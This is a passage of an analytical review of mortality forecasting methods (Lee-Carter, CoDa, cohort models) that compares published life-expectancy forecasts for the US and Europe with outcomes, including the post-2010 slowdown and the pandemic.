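Nigri, Shang and Ungolo (2026), in *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework*, forecast death rates for six groups of causes in the United States and France. They fit the models to 20 years of US data up to 2008 and forecast 2009–2023, which includes the pandemic. They compare CoDa with a separate Lee-Carter model for each cause and with two versions of a new model that forecasts total deaths and their division among causes together.

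For US women, CoDa had the smallest mean absolute error across causes, 0.0010, compared with 0.0033 for the separate Lee-Carter models. Taken at face value, the figures for deaths from all causes combined make CoDa by far the least accurate method, with an error of 0.081, compared with 0.0047 for Lee-Carter and 0.0039 for the better new version.

These two results for CoDa cannot come from the same set of forecasts. The error in a total cannot exceed the sum of the errors in its parts, and CoDa's errors for the six groups of causes add up to 0.006. The reported all-cause error is 13 times that sum. It is also about as large in the years used for fitting (0.083) as in the withheld years, whereas a poor forecast would normally do worse in the withheld years. Nigri and colleagues point out that CoDa models life-table deaths rather than death rates, and a mismatch between the two quantities is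 the most likely explanation. The all-cause result is therefore weak evidence against CoDa as a way of forecasting life expectancy.

### From 25 years to 50

Pension systems and population projections need forecasts 50 years ahead or more, far beyond the horizons of most of these tests. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues ran a longer test, with horizons of 5 to 50 years, for the eight countries with data back to 1900: Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The table compares the average RMSEs, in years, from this test and the shorter one for the same countries.

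| Quantity extended | Women, up to 25 years | Women, up to 50 years | Men, up to 25 years | Men, up to 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| Probabilities of dying | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 1.96 |
| Life-table deaths | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Survivors | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Life expectancy | 0.56 | 3.23 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

For women, the rate-based models were the most accurate in the shorter test, but in the longer one they were less accurate than the models of life-table deaths and survivors. The linear model of life expectancy ranked in the middle for women in the shorter test and had an error of more than three years in the longer one. For men, it was the best model in the shorter test, but the model of survivors was clearly better in the longer one.

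The straight line failed because it was fitted to data from 1900 to the 1960s or 1970s and so extended the rapid gains of the early twentieth century. Much of that early progress came from saving children, whereas the typical death avoided in later decades added far fewer years. The model of death rates lets the gains shrink, but it assumes constant rates of improvement and so missed much of the later acceleration at older ages.

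The two tests differ in fitting period and test years as well as in horizon, so the horizon alone may not explain the change in ranking. But there is reason to expect rankings to change with horizon, because a forecast's error has two main parts that behave differently over time. The error in the starting level stays about the same size or shrinks, while the error in the yearly trend builds up every year. If one model starts 0.5 years too low and falls behind by a further 0.01 years each year, while another starts only 0.1 years too low but falls behind by 0.04 years each year, the second model is more accurate for about the first 13 years and the first is more accurate after that.

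| Years ahead | Error of the first model | Error of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.10 |

The second model is better for the first 13 years and worse after that. Because the average forecast in the 25-year test is only eight years ahead, the second model could easily score better in such a test. Booth and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data, where errors in the trend soon made up most of the total error.

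Differences between models also have less time to develop in a short test. A model of life-table deaths forecasts faster improvement than a model of death rates, but after ten years the two forecasts have hardly diverged, and random fluctuations and errors in the starting level can easily hide the difference.

The results also depend on the test period. Tests that end in 2014 include only a few years of the slowdown in mortality improvement that began around 2010. They also cover the years in which men's life expectancy rose unusually fast, which favoured the models with the largest forecast gains. Rate-based models would probably perform better in a test ending in 2019, especially for men, because it would include more of the slowdown.

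Longer tests cannot easily solve these problems, because the data cover too few years. In the eight-country test, each population provides only one 50-year forecast, which predicts 2014 from data ending in 1964, when the decline in deaths from heart disease had barely begun.

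## Published forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters who publish in advance cannot know the outcome, whereas those who test models on withheld data may already know it. Forecasts published in advance are much rarer than such tests, though, and most come from statistical offices that combine extrapolation with judgement. Mortality also departed from trend twice during the period many of them cover. Improvement slowed in many rich countries from about 2010, and COVID-19 caused additional deaths from 2020 to 2022.

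### Lee and Carter's forecast of 1992

In 1992 Lee and Carter forecast that US life expectancy for both sexes combined would rise by 10.5 years between 1989 and 2065, to 86.05. A 2023 review of the method by Basellini and colleagues includes a 30-year evaluation of this forecast.

Lee and Carter's forecast of US life expectancy was accurate at first. Between 1989 and 1997, life expectancy rose by very nearly the amount they had forecast, which was almost twice the gain projected by the actuaries of the Social Security Administration, the agency that runs the US public pension.

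The forecast has been less accurate in later years. It rises from an implied life expectancy of 75.55 years in 1989 to 86.05 in 2065. Gains shrink over time in a Lee-Carter forecast, so its values between those years lie above a straight line joining the two points. Recorded life expectancy is now below even that line.

| Year | Straight line to the 2065 forecast | Recorded life expectancy | Shortfall |
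|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 0.9 |
| 2020 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 1.4 |

Lee and Carter's forecast was already at least 0.9 years too high before the pandemic began. Part of this gap may have existed from the start, because they began with the model's fitted death rates instead of the observed ones. To reach the forecast value of 86.05 in 2065, life expectancy would have to rise by 0.17 years annually from 2024, somewhat faster than the average of 0.14 that Lee and Carter forecast.

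Most of the rest of the gap probably opened after 2010. In the US data used by *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026), remaining life expectancy at 35 rose by an average of 0.12 years per year between 2000 and 2019, but by only 0.03 per year between 2010 and 2019. These averages imply a gain of about 0.20 per year between 2000 and 2010.

The error probably lies mainly at younger adult ages. *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) compares recorded remaining life expectancy for US men aged 60 with Lee-Carter forecasts fitted to data from 1950–1980, 1960–1990, 1970–2000 and 1980–2010. All four forecasts were too low. They were made after the event, but they suggest that the method underestimates improvements in older men's survival. If so, a forecast of life expectancy at birth that was too high must have been too optimistic about younger people. One likely reason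 is drug overdoses, which still killed about 70,000 Americans in 2025, after a decline.

### Social Security's forecasts of the same years

Social Security's actuaries assume a long-run yearly fall in death rates and move gradually towards it from recent experience, rather than extrapolating a time index. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* still uses assumed long-run rates of change. Each annual report gives an intermediate forecast, with low-cost and high-cost scenarios as an informal range of uncertainty.

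*Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) compared the agency's reports from 1982 to 2010 with recorded life expectancy. Every report underestimated men's life expectancy in 2010. For women, some reports from the mid-1980s were too high and later ones too low. All the reports published after 2000 underestimated life expectancy in 2010 for both sexes, at birth and at 65, and the recorded values fell outside their forecast ranges. For men at 65, only one of the 29 reports gave a range that contained the recorded value. Underestimating life expectancy makes the pension system's finances look healthier than they are, because people who live longer draw benefits for longer.

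Kashin and colleagues considered whether the recession of 2007–2009 could explain the errors, because mortality tends to fall when unemployment rises. Unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points, which earlier studies suggest would lower death rates by about 2.3 percent. The errors in the 2010 report, 0.6 years for men and 0.8 for women, correspond to death rates 5.2 and 7.6 percent lower than forecast. The recession could therefore account for less than half of each error.

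The Social Security Administration's actuaries gave a different explanation in a May 2015 note, *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports*. They examined life expectancy at 65 and attributed the errors to changes in pace that nobody could have recognised at the time.

| Period | Average yearly fall in the death rate at 65 and over |
|---|---|
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
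| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

Each report relies on data that end about four years before publication. The reports of 1982 and 1987 carried forward the rapid progress of the 1970s, and their forecasts for women were far too high. The reports of 1992, 1997 and 2002 matched the slow progress up to 1998 well, but they and the 2007 report missed the large gains of 2004 to 2009. Mortality among older women had stopped improving between 1990 and 2002, so the forecast for them was flat just before the rate began to fall quickly. A forecaster who assumed in 1999 that the death rate would keep falling by 0.25 percent a year would have overestimated the 2010 rate by 16 percent.

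The two groups also disagreed about data. Kashin and colleagues used the Human Mortality Database, in which US life expectancy at 65 rises 0.4 years more between 1982 and 2010 than in the Medicare records the actuaries use. The actuaries warned against judging a forecast based on one source by outcomes from the other. But Kashin and colleagues had repeated their analysis with Social Security's data and found no important differences, and the actuaries' own charts show the same missed gains.

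Changes in the pace of mortality improvement explain why the forecasts were wrong in both directions, but they don't justify the narrow ranges. By 2000 the actuaries had seen yearly improvement at older ages rise from almost nothing to nearly 2 percent, then fall to a quarter of a percent, so a realistic range had to allow for another change.

### Official forecasts in Europe

*Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) covers forecasts that statistical agencies in 14 European countries had published since 1950. It includes every variant of each forecast, because the agencies seldom stated which one they thought most likely. Forecasts of life expectancy at birth were too low by 1.0 to 1.3 years on average ten years ahead, and by 3.2 to 3.4 years twenty years ahead.

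Ten years ahead, the mean absolute error was about 1.3 years, only slightly larger than the bias, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Keilman and Pham estimated a 20 percent chance that a ten-year forecast for women would be wrong by at least 1.9 years. Between 10 and 25 years ahead, the error grew by 0.2 years per year. Life expectancy in developed countries was rising by only 0.1 to 0.2 years per year, so many agencies must have forecast almost no increase beyond the first decade.

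*European Mortality Forecasts* (Keilman and Kristoffersen, 2020) lists official forecasts that held mortality constant after a certain year: the Norwegian forecast of 1990 (after 2010), the Dutch forecast of 1995 (after 2010), the Danish forecast of 1997 (after 2012), the Austrian forecast of 1990 (after 2015) and the Swedish forecast of 1994 (after 2025). Men's life expectancy had risen slowly or fallen in the 1950s and early 1960s, and forecasters concluded that it was near a limit. They did not foresee the long decline in deaths from heart disease. During the 1990s, the agencies stopped holding mortality constant, but the gains they forecast were still too small.

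In 1993 Statistics Norway forecast that life expectancy for Norwegian men would be 79 years in 2050. By 2018 it had already reached 81, and the agency had raised its forecast for 2050 to 87, according to Keilman's *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy*. The forecast for women rose from 84.5 to 89.

Keilman extended the trend in these revisions to get 97 years for men in 2050, and expected the true figure to be closer to 97 than to 87. That is hard to believe. Even the midpoint of 92 would require life expectancy to rise by 0.34 years annually for 32 years, while the world record for female life expectancy has risen by only about 0.25 years annually since 1840. Repeated forecasts that were too low show that forecasters adjusted slowly, but they do not show that the next forecast will be too low by a similar amount.

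Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found that official demographic forecasts in 25 European countries did not improve in accuracy over 25 years, despite better data and methods. Official forecasts of life expectancy have been both too low and too high. French official forecasts published between 1970 and 1995 all underestimated it, but *New life expectancy forecasts are too optimistic* reports that French official forecasts have often been too high. Both can be true if the overestimates come from forecasts published in other years. Agencies that stopped assuming an upper limit on life expectancy in the 1990s could also overestimate it by more.

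### The slowdown after 2010

Keilman and Kristoffersen use a simple formula to show how forecasts for a fixed year, such as 2050, change from one edition to the next. If an agency starts each forecast from the latest recorded value and always assumes the same yearly gain,

revision = years between forecasts × (actual yearly gain − assumed yearly gain)

Suppose an agency assumes that life expectancy will rise by 0.15 years annually and updates its forecast every three years. If life expectancy actually rises by 0.25 years annually, each update raises the forecast for 2050 by 0.3 years, and if it rises by only 0.05, each update lowers the forecast by 0.3.

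The downward revisions came after 2010. The UK forecast of life expectancy in 2050 fell by one year for both men and women between the 2014 and 2016 editions. The Austrian forecast fell by 0.58 years between 2015 and 2016, and the Swedish forecast for women fell by 0.55 years between 2017 and 2018. Danish forecasts stopped rising in about 2013, while those for Norway and Japan kept rising.

The British cut of one year in two years is too large to be explained by a lower starting point alone. If the assumption about future gains had not changed, the assumed gain would have had to exceed the actual one by 0.5 years a year, far more than any agency assumed. The Office for National Statistics had also assumed slower future gains, because life expectancy had risen less than projected since mid-2014. Keilman and Kristoffersen think forecasters rely too heavily on the latest trend, both when raising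 and when lowering their forecasts, and expect the downward revisions to stop if the stagnation proves temporary.

A single year's mortality can also change a forecast. Statistics Netherlands attributed its downward revision to high mortality in late 2016 and a limited decline in early 2017. Unusually low mortality in 2014 had raised its previous forecast, particularly for women.

It is difficult to say how long the slowdown lasted because the pandemic interrupted it. In the United States it covered all of 2010–2019. The US death rate, adjusted for age, was about 4 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station, which is an average fall of less than 0.7 percent a year. The UN's long-run assumption requires about 1.2 percent a year, so with the pandemic years included, the United States has not yet returned even to that modest pace.

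### How long the pandemic lowered life expectancy

US life expectancy fell by 1.8 years in 2020. It did not pass its 2019 level until 2024, when it reached a record 79.0 years, up from 78.4 in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024* attributes the recovery to falling death rates from heart disease, cancer and overdoses as well as the end of the pandemic.

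The US age-adjusted death rate fell by another 4.6 percent in 2025, to a record low of 689.2 per 100,000, as Tsai reports in *Provisional Data* (2026). The underlying report, *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), covers 99.9 percent of the death records received for the year. It does not give a life expectancy for 2025, but the record-low death rate makes another record life expectancy likely.

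The WHO estimates that global life expectancy had almost returned to its 2019 level by 2023. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years people live in good health, was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level, according to Global Issues.

Life expectancy can return to its 2019 level and still be below what was forecast. According to the UN's figures, global life expectancy rose by 0.32 years a year between 1995 and 2019. At that rate, it would have reached 74.2 years in 2024, 0.9 years above the UN's estimate for that year. Some of this gap might have appeared even without the pandemic, because gains tend to shrink as life expectancy rises.

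### Fitting models to the pandemic years

The pandemic is a serious problem for Lee-Carter because the standard random walk makes every shock permanent. A jump in death rates in the last year of data raises the forecast rates for all future years. It also distorts the drift, as any unusual end year does.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the US death rate fell by 1 percent a year from 1989 to 2019. The 2025 rate was 4 percent below the 2019 rate and 22 percent below the 2021 rate, so the 2021 rate was about 23 percent above the 2019 rate. The 2024 rate was close to the 2019 rate. The table shows what a random walk with drift forecasts for 2049 from data that start in 1989 and end in each of these years.

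| Last year of data | Death rate in that year (2019 = 100) | Estimated yearly improvement | Forecast death rate in 2049 (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 1.0% | 74 |
| 2021 | 123 | 0.3% | 113 |
| 2024 | 100 | 0.9% | 81 |

With data to 2021, the forecast death rate in 2049 is higher than the actual rate in 2019. At roughly ten years of life lost per death, that lowers forecast life expectancy by about four years compared with the forecast using data to 2019. Using data to 2024 lowers it by about 0.9 years. The forecast using data to 2024 may well be the better one, because there really were five years without progress.

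*Advanced Techniques in Mortality Trend Estimation* (2023) compares three ways to handle the pandemic in a forecast. One is to stop fitting at 2019 and assume that the pandemic has no lasting effect. Another is to add a separate term for the pandemic and keep it in the forecast, as though the pandemic never ended. The third is to let that term shrink to zero over a few years while the underlying trend stays the same. *Periodic evaluation of defined-contribution pension fund* (2025) takes a similar approach within Lee-Carter, adding temporary jumps so that a shock does not become part of the long-term trend.

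US data are now strong evidence against a permanent effect of the pandemic on mortality. The death rate in 2025 was 4 percent below its 2019 level, and would have been 6 percent below if it had kept falling by 1 percent a year. A forecast that used data only through 2019 and assumed this decline would therefore have been only about 2 percent too low for 2025, although it would have been badly wrong for 2020 and 2021.

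*The long shadow of pandemic* fits a model of death rates by age and cause to US data up to 2023, then forecasts 2024 in two ways, both starting from the observed 2023 rates. One forecast assumes the pandemic's remaining effect stays constant, and the other assumes it continues to fade. With fading, the 90 percent prediction interval for remaining life expectancy at 35 in 2024 was 42.86 to 43.67 years. The recorded value was 43.58, near the top of the interval, so mortality probably recovered faster than the model's central forecast. Without fading, forecast death rates would have been even higher and further from the outcome. However, this comparison covers only one year, and life expectancy also rose in 2024 because overdose deaths fell, which has little to do with how fast a pandemic's effect fades.

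The fading model projects that life expectancy at age 35 will rise by 0.10 years annually from 2023 to 2030 and by about 0.06 years annually after that. The gain to 2030 includes the last of the recovery. A trend fitted only to the years since 2021 would project the rebound forward as if it were lasting progress, much as a trend fitted to Danish data from 1990 onwards extends a recovery from an earlier stagnation.

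Recovery may also differ between ages. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) fits a model to French weekly deaths from 1990 to 2019 and forecasts 2020–2024 using observed temperatures and influenza activity. After 2022, death rates for women aged 70 to 74 in the three regions shown still fell outside the 95 percent prediction intervals. The paper interprets this as excess mortality left over from the pandemic. An overly optimistic trend in the model would produce the same result, which is plausible because mortality improvement slowed in the 2010s. The two explanations are hard to separate using data from after 2019.

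### What a few overlapping forecasts can show

Published forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than the number of comparisons suggests. Lee and Carter's 1992 forecast missed in 2019, 2023 and 2024, but each later error largely includes the one before it. Of the 29 Social Security ranges for men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010, 28 missed. These are closer to one or two independent failures, because all the ranges concern the same outcome and reports published a year apart use almost the same data. Keilman and Pham's collection has only five errors for Belgium and four for Italy in forecasts of men's life expectancy ten years ahead, even counting variants of the same forecast.

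How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. In 1997 Lee and Carter's forecast looked excellent and Social Security's looked too low. Anyone judging official forecasts in 2010 would have concluded that forecasters should predict larger gains, but by 2019 doing so would have made American forecasts worse. As in tests on withheld data, models that forecast small gains look better after a decade of slow gains, and the ranking reverses after a decade of fast gains.

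Published official forecasts are also a poor way to judge mortality models, because they combine a method with judgement about its inputs. Kashin and colleagues complain that Social Security does not fully disclose how it makes its forecasts, so nobody outside the agency can rerun them with a different method and the same data. Lee and Carter's forecast is easier to interpret because it came from a published formula, but it is only one forecast for one country.

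Even a few forecasts can refute a strong assumption. Norwegian men's life expectancy passed the level forecast for 2050 more than 30 years early. That error is too large to blame on an unlucky choice of years, and it shows that the agency was wrong to expect progress to stop. Choosing between a rate-based and a deaths-based model is much harder, because their forecasts for the first decade or two often differ by less than the errors that arose when the pace of progress changed in the United States and Europe.

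## Forecasts for generations still alive

Forecasts for living generations combine recorded mortality with projected mortality. By 2025, 85 years were on record for people born in 1940, and about 20 remained to be forecast if the longest-lived among them reach 105. For people born in 2000, 25 years were on record and 80 remained, according to *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations*, a summary by the French demographic institute INED. Because few people die before 25, the cohort life expectancy of people born in 2000 depends almost entirely on the mortality model.

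### Completing a life from its first years

Most forecasters use a period model to complete a generation's death rates. They forecast rates for every age and calendar year, then select the rate at each age for the year the generation reaches it. These rates form a diagonal on a grid of ages and years. Basellini, Kjærgaard and Camarda (2020), in *An age-at-death distribution approach to forecast cohort mortality*, call this method inefficient and propose using cohort data alone.

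C-STAD is a cohort version of the segmented transformation model, which shifts and stretches a standard curve of adult deaths. C-STAD starts at age 40 and has two extra parameters for the shape of the curve below its peak. How it forecasts a generation's remaining deaths depends on how much of that generation's life is over. In an illustration with data to 2015, people born up to 1905 have complete records, so every parameter comes from recorded deaths. Those born from 1906 to 1925 have passed the most common age at death, so only the spread of deaths above that age relies on incomplete data.

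People born from 1926 onwards have not yet reached the age at which deaths peak. For them, the forecaster extrapolates the shift and the upper spread from older generations, then chooses the other three parameters to match the deaths recorded so far. The forecast peak age for women born in 1970 therefore continues the trend in older generations, and their own deaths up to their mid-forties affect only the curve below that age.

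Basellini and Camarda (2022), in *Lee-Carter Cohort Mortality Forecasts*, rearranged the Lee-Carter model so that its index belongs to a year of birth c instead of a calendar year:

ln m(x,c) = a(x) + b(x) × k(c) + error

A generation's death rates at the ages it has already passed determine its k(c), and the a and b values then give its rates at later ages, with no time-series forecast. Suppose b is 0.05 at age 30 and 0.02 at age 80. If a generation's death rate at 30 is 10 percent below the average, k(c) is about −2, and the model puts its death rate at 80 about 4 percent below the average. The weakness is that many deaths at 30 come from accidents, violence and drugs, which do little to predict heart disease at 80.

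In a later test on withheld data, Basellini and Camarda (2025) found in *Forecasting cohort mortality* that their own cohort smoothing method was more accurate than two cohort versions of Lee-Carter and the usual approach of reading the diagonal of a period forecast.

### Six methods in 23 countries

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, by José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, uses six methods to forecast the remaining mortality of people born from 1939 to 2000 in 23 high-income countries. Four of the methods forecast death rates by calendar year, then take the rate at each age from the year a birth cohort reaches that age. These are Lee-Carter, CoDa, the United Nations projections of 2024, and CP-splines, which extends a smooth surface of death rates under constraints that keep it demographically plausible. The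 other two, C-STAD and Linear Lee-Carter, model mortality directly by birth cohort.

They compared the forecasts with the generations born from 1900 to 1938, the last that they treat as fully observed. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Cohort Life Expectancy is no Longer Rising as Quickly* (2025) reports that cohort life expectancy rose from 62 to about 80 years over those birth years. Among women, the highest life expectancy in any of the countries rose by 0.46 years per birth year, and the median country's by 0.48. If the highest figure had kept rising at the same rate, women born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average.

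| Method | Gain per birth year, leading country | Gain per birth year, median country | Slowdown, leading country | Slowdown, median country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 0.23 | 37% | 52% |
| C-STAD | 0.28 | 0.27 | 39% | 44% |
| Lee-Carter | 0.27 | 0.22 | 41% | 54% |
| CoDa | 0.24 | 0.27 | 48% | 44% |
| United Nations | 0.23 | 0.20 | 50% | 58% |
| Linear Lee-Carter | 0.22 | 0.23 | 52% | 52% |

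All six methods forecast a slowdown, and none forecasts a life expectancy of 100 for any of these generations. Life expectancy is 80 years for people born in 1938. With the forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, it would reach roughly 94 to 98 for those born in 2000, compared with about 108 at the earlier pace. The agreement partly reflects the choice of methods, since none of the six extends life expectancy itself in a straight line, as the simplest direct models do.

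In the 18-country study, models of life-table deaths gave larger gains than models of death rates in all 36 populations. That ordering holds only partly for generations still alive. CoDa gives a larger gain than Lee-Carter in the median country (0.27 against 0.22) but a smaller one in the leading country (0.24 against 0.27). The leading country is whichever has the highest figure for a given birth year and method, so the two leading-country gains may come from different countries. Andrade and colleagues also dropped Japan from the CoDa forecasts because its results were implausible. Japanese women had one of the largest gaps between the two kinds of model in the 18-country study, so excluding Japan probably slows the rise in the highest CoDa figure.

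The yardstick of 0.46 is also higher than the pace implied by the record line for period life expectancy, which rises by 0.25 years per calendar year. If all deaths move to later ages at that pace, a woman born one year after another dies 1.33 calendar years later and is 0.33 years older at death (0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33). Continuing the record line through the postponement of old-age deaths would therefore add 0.33 years per birth year. The forecasts for the leading country are 13 to 34 percent slower than that, compared with 37 to 52 percent slower than 0.46, so they are weaker evidence against the record line than the larger gap suggests.

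Andrade and colleagues forecast cohort rather than period life expectancy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Several mortality crises early in the twentieth century temporarily lowered period life expectancy, while cohort life expectancy kept rising across the generations that lived through them.

### Checking the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938

Lee-Carter forecasts have often been too low, so the slowdown could be an artefact of the forecasting methods. Andrade and colleagues tested this by using five of the methods to forecast life expectancy for the 20 generations born from 1919 to 1938, for whom it is known. The UN's projections were not available for this test. They then compared the average error with the gap between the old trend line and the new forecasts for people born from 1939 to 1958. If the error were as large as the gap, bias alone could account for the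 slowdown.

| Method | Miss, leading country | Distance from trend line, leading country | Miss as share of distance | Miss, median country | Distance from trend line, median country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 2.37 | 3.01 | 79% | 1.31 | 2.10 |
| CoDa | 2.06 | 2.85 | 72% | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| Linear Lee-Carter | 1.53 | 3.62 | 42% | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| C-STAD | 0.92 | 2.98 | 31% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
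| CP-splines | 0.36 | 2.75 | 13% | 1.33 | 2.26 |

For the leading country, the forecast errors are always smaller in years than the shortfalls, and Andrade and colleagues conclude that bias alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The Lee-Carter and CoDa forecasts add little support for that conclusion. If Lee-Carter is too low by as much as it was before, only about 0.6 years of its 3-year shortfall is real.

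The case depends mainly on CP-splines, whose forecasts for the leading country missed by about four months and were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Some of that success may be luck, because CP-splines had the largest error of the five methods for the median country. C-STAD's error for the median country was larger than its distance from the trend line, so the check cannot rule out bias in that forecast.

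The check also leaves out the hardest cases, because it ends with people born in 1958 and later generations have more years still to forecast. The 20 neighbouring generations it covers lived through much the same decades, so they amount to far fewer than 20 separate tests.

### The ages where the gains shrank

Much of the slowdown does not depend on a forecast. Andrade and colleagues used a method by the demographer Eduardo Arriaga to calculate how much of each change in cohort life expectancy comes from lower mortality in each age group. The table gives the average yearly contributions, in years, for Switzerland, which often leads the 23 countries. The forecasts come from CP-splines. Andrade and colleagues report similar results for other countries.

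| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Share of the slowdown | Born 1939–2000, future improvement doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16% | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.32 |

Falling mortality under age 5 produced almost half of the earlier generations' gains in life expectancy. Smaller improvements at those ages account for 54 percent of the slowdown, and smaller improvements at all ages up to 20 account for 70 percent. Everyone in the study had already passed those ages, so this part of the slowdown is observed rather than forecast.

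They are also hard to reverse. If 4 in 1,000 children die before age 5, preventing all of those deaths would add about 0.3 years to life expectancy, and that gain could be made only once. For Swiss generations born before 1939, falling mortality in this age group added 0.24 years to life expectancy with each successive birth year.

In the last column, death rates fall twice as fast as forecast at all ages, and Swiss life expectancy rises by 0.32 years per birth year, well below the country's earlier pace of 0.52. Nearly all the extra gain comes after age 60. If the other ages contributed as much as in that column, the over-60s would have to contribute about 0.40 for the total to return to 0.52. That is between three and four times what they contributed for people born from 1900 to 1938.

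The test gives much less support to the level of the forecast. A difference of 0.12 years per birth year adds up to about seven years of life between the generations of 1939 and 2000. So Swiss people born in this period will almost certainly gain less per birth year than their grandparents did, but how long those born in 2000 will live, which a pension fund needs to know, remains very uncertain.

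Andrade and colleagues excluded people born after 2000 because they required at least 20 years of recorded deaths, and they do not claim that the forecast pace will continue. Further reductions in child mortality can add very little to the life expectancy of these younger generations. Their gains will depend on their death rates at older ages, which no one has yet observed.

### American generations completed in two ways

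*All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* (Holford, McKay and colleagues, 2025) uses 179 million deaths from 1969 to 2020 to estimate cohort life expectancy for people born from 1900 to 2000. Its model treats the log death rate as the sum of the effects of age, birth year and calendar year. After age 35, the log death rate rises with age in a straight line, with the same slope for every generation in a state. For people born in 2000, the data cover only the first 20 years of life, and the model projects death rates from there to 2119.

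Researchers found that cohort life expectancy for women in many Southern states barely rose between the generations born in 1900 and 2000. It fell by 0.7 years in Oklahoma and rose by 20 years in New York. The researchers advised caution in using the figures for prediction.

Pifarré i Arolas, Andrade Santacruz and Fletcher (2026), two of whom also wrote the 23-country study, dispute this picture in *Life expectancy gains across US states between 1941 and 2000*. Using the United States Mortality Database and different methods, they found gains for both sexes in every state, typically of more than five years. Gains ranged from 7 to 8 years in Oklahoma and Arkansas to more than 14 for men in Arizona, New Mexico and South Carolina. For women in Mississippi, they estimate a gain of roughly 7 years, where Holford and colleagues had found none over 50 years, according to the La Follette School of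 Public Affairs' *New study challenges bleak picture of U.S. state gaps in longevity gains*. That gap is wider than the roughly four years separating the six methods for the leading country.

One likely source of the gap is that the model of Holford and colleagues applies the same birth-year effect at every age. If a generation's death rate at 30 is 20 percent higher than its predecessor's, perhaps because of overdoses, the model carries the 20 percent increase forward to age 80. Migration is another difficulty, because people often die in a different state from the one where they were born. In Washington, DC, estimated life expectancy rises from 63.9 years for women born in 1900 to 93.0 for those born in 2000, and Holford and colleagues suggest that richer people moving in may be part of the reason.

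Despite universal gains since 1941, American adults are not necessarily doing better than their elders. Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics*, examined deaths from 1979 to 2023 and found that mortality generally improved from one generation to the next up to those born in the 1950s, then generally worsened. Among people born after 1970, death rates from heart disease, cancer and external causes all worsened in young and middle adulthood. A generation can gain years from better survival in childhood and lose some of them in adulthood. If the adult losses persist into old age, methods that extend national trends by calendar year will overestimate life expectancy for Americans now under 55.

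### Evidence from Western Europe

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, cite the 23-country study, which Camarda also worked on, as support for a slowdown. But their own data, on period life expectancy in 450 regions of 13 countries, are more mixed. They compared the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy with the tenth with the lowest.

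| Regions | Men, 1992–1999 | Men, 2010–2019 | Women, 1992–1999 | Women, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Lowest tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

The figures are days of life expectancy gained per year. Gains in the lowest tenth more than halved, while those in the highest tenth held up much better, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that life expectancy can keep rising. For women this is weak evidence, because a gain of 44 days a year, or 0.12 years, is half the pace of the record line and about equal to the long-run pace the UN assumes.

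They link the slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74. Mortality at these ages rose across large areas, particularly in Germany and France. People of those ages in the 2010s were born between 1936 and 1964, so nearly all of them belong to the generations in the 23-country forecasts. Forecasts that assume the earlier improvement at these ages continues already underestimate deaths in the regions where mortality rose.

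## How uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon

A single figure for the life expectancy of people born in 2000 does not show how wrong it could be, so many forecasters add a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, 95 percent intervals should contain about 19 out of 20 outcomes. In tests they often contain far fewer, because the usual calculation includes only some of the possible sources of error.

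### Yearly shocks and the estimated trend

The usual calculation starts from the random walk with drift that Lee and Carter used for their time index. It also applies to models in which life expectancy itself follows a random walk. The yearly shocks have variance s².

Over the next h years the shocks add up. They are independent, so their sum has variance h × s². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift by averaging n past yearly changes. Random shocks affect that average too, which gives it a variance of s²/n. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after h years it is h times as large and its variance is h² times as large. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

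forecast variance = s² × (h + h²/n)

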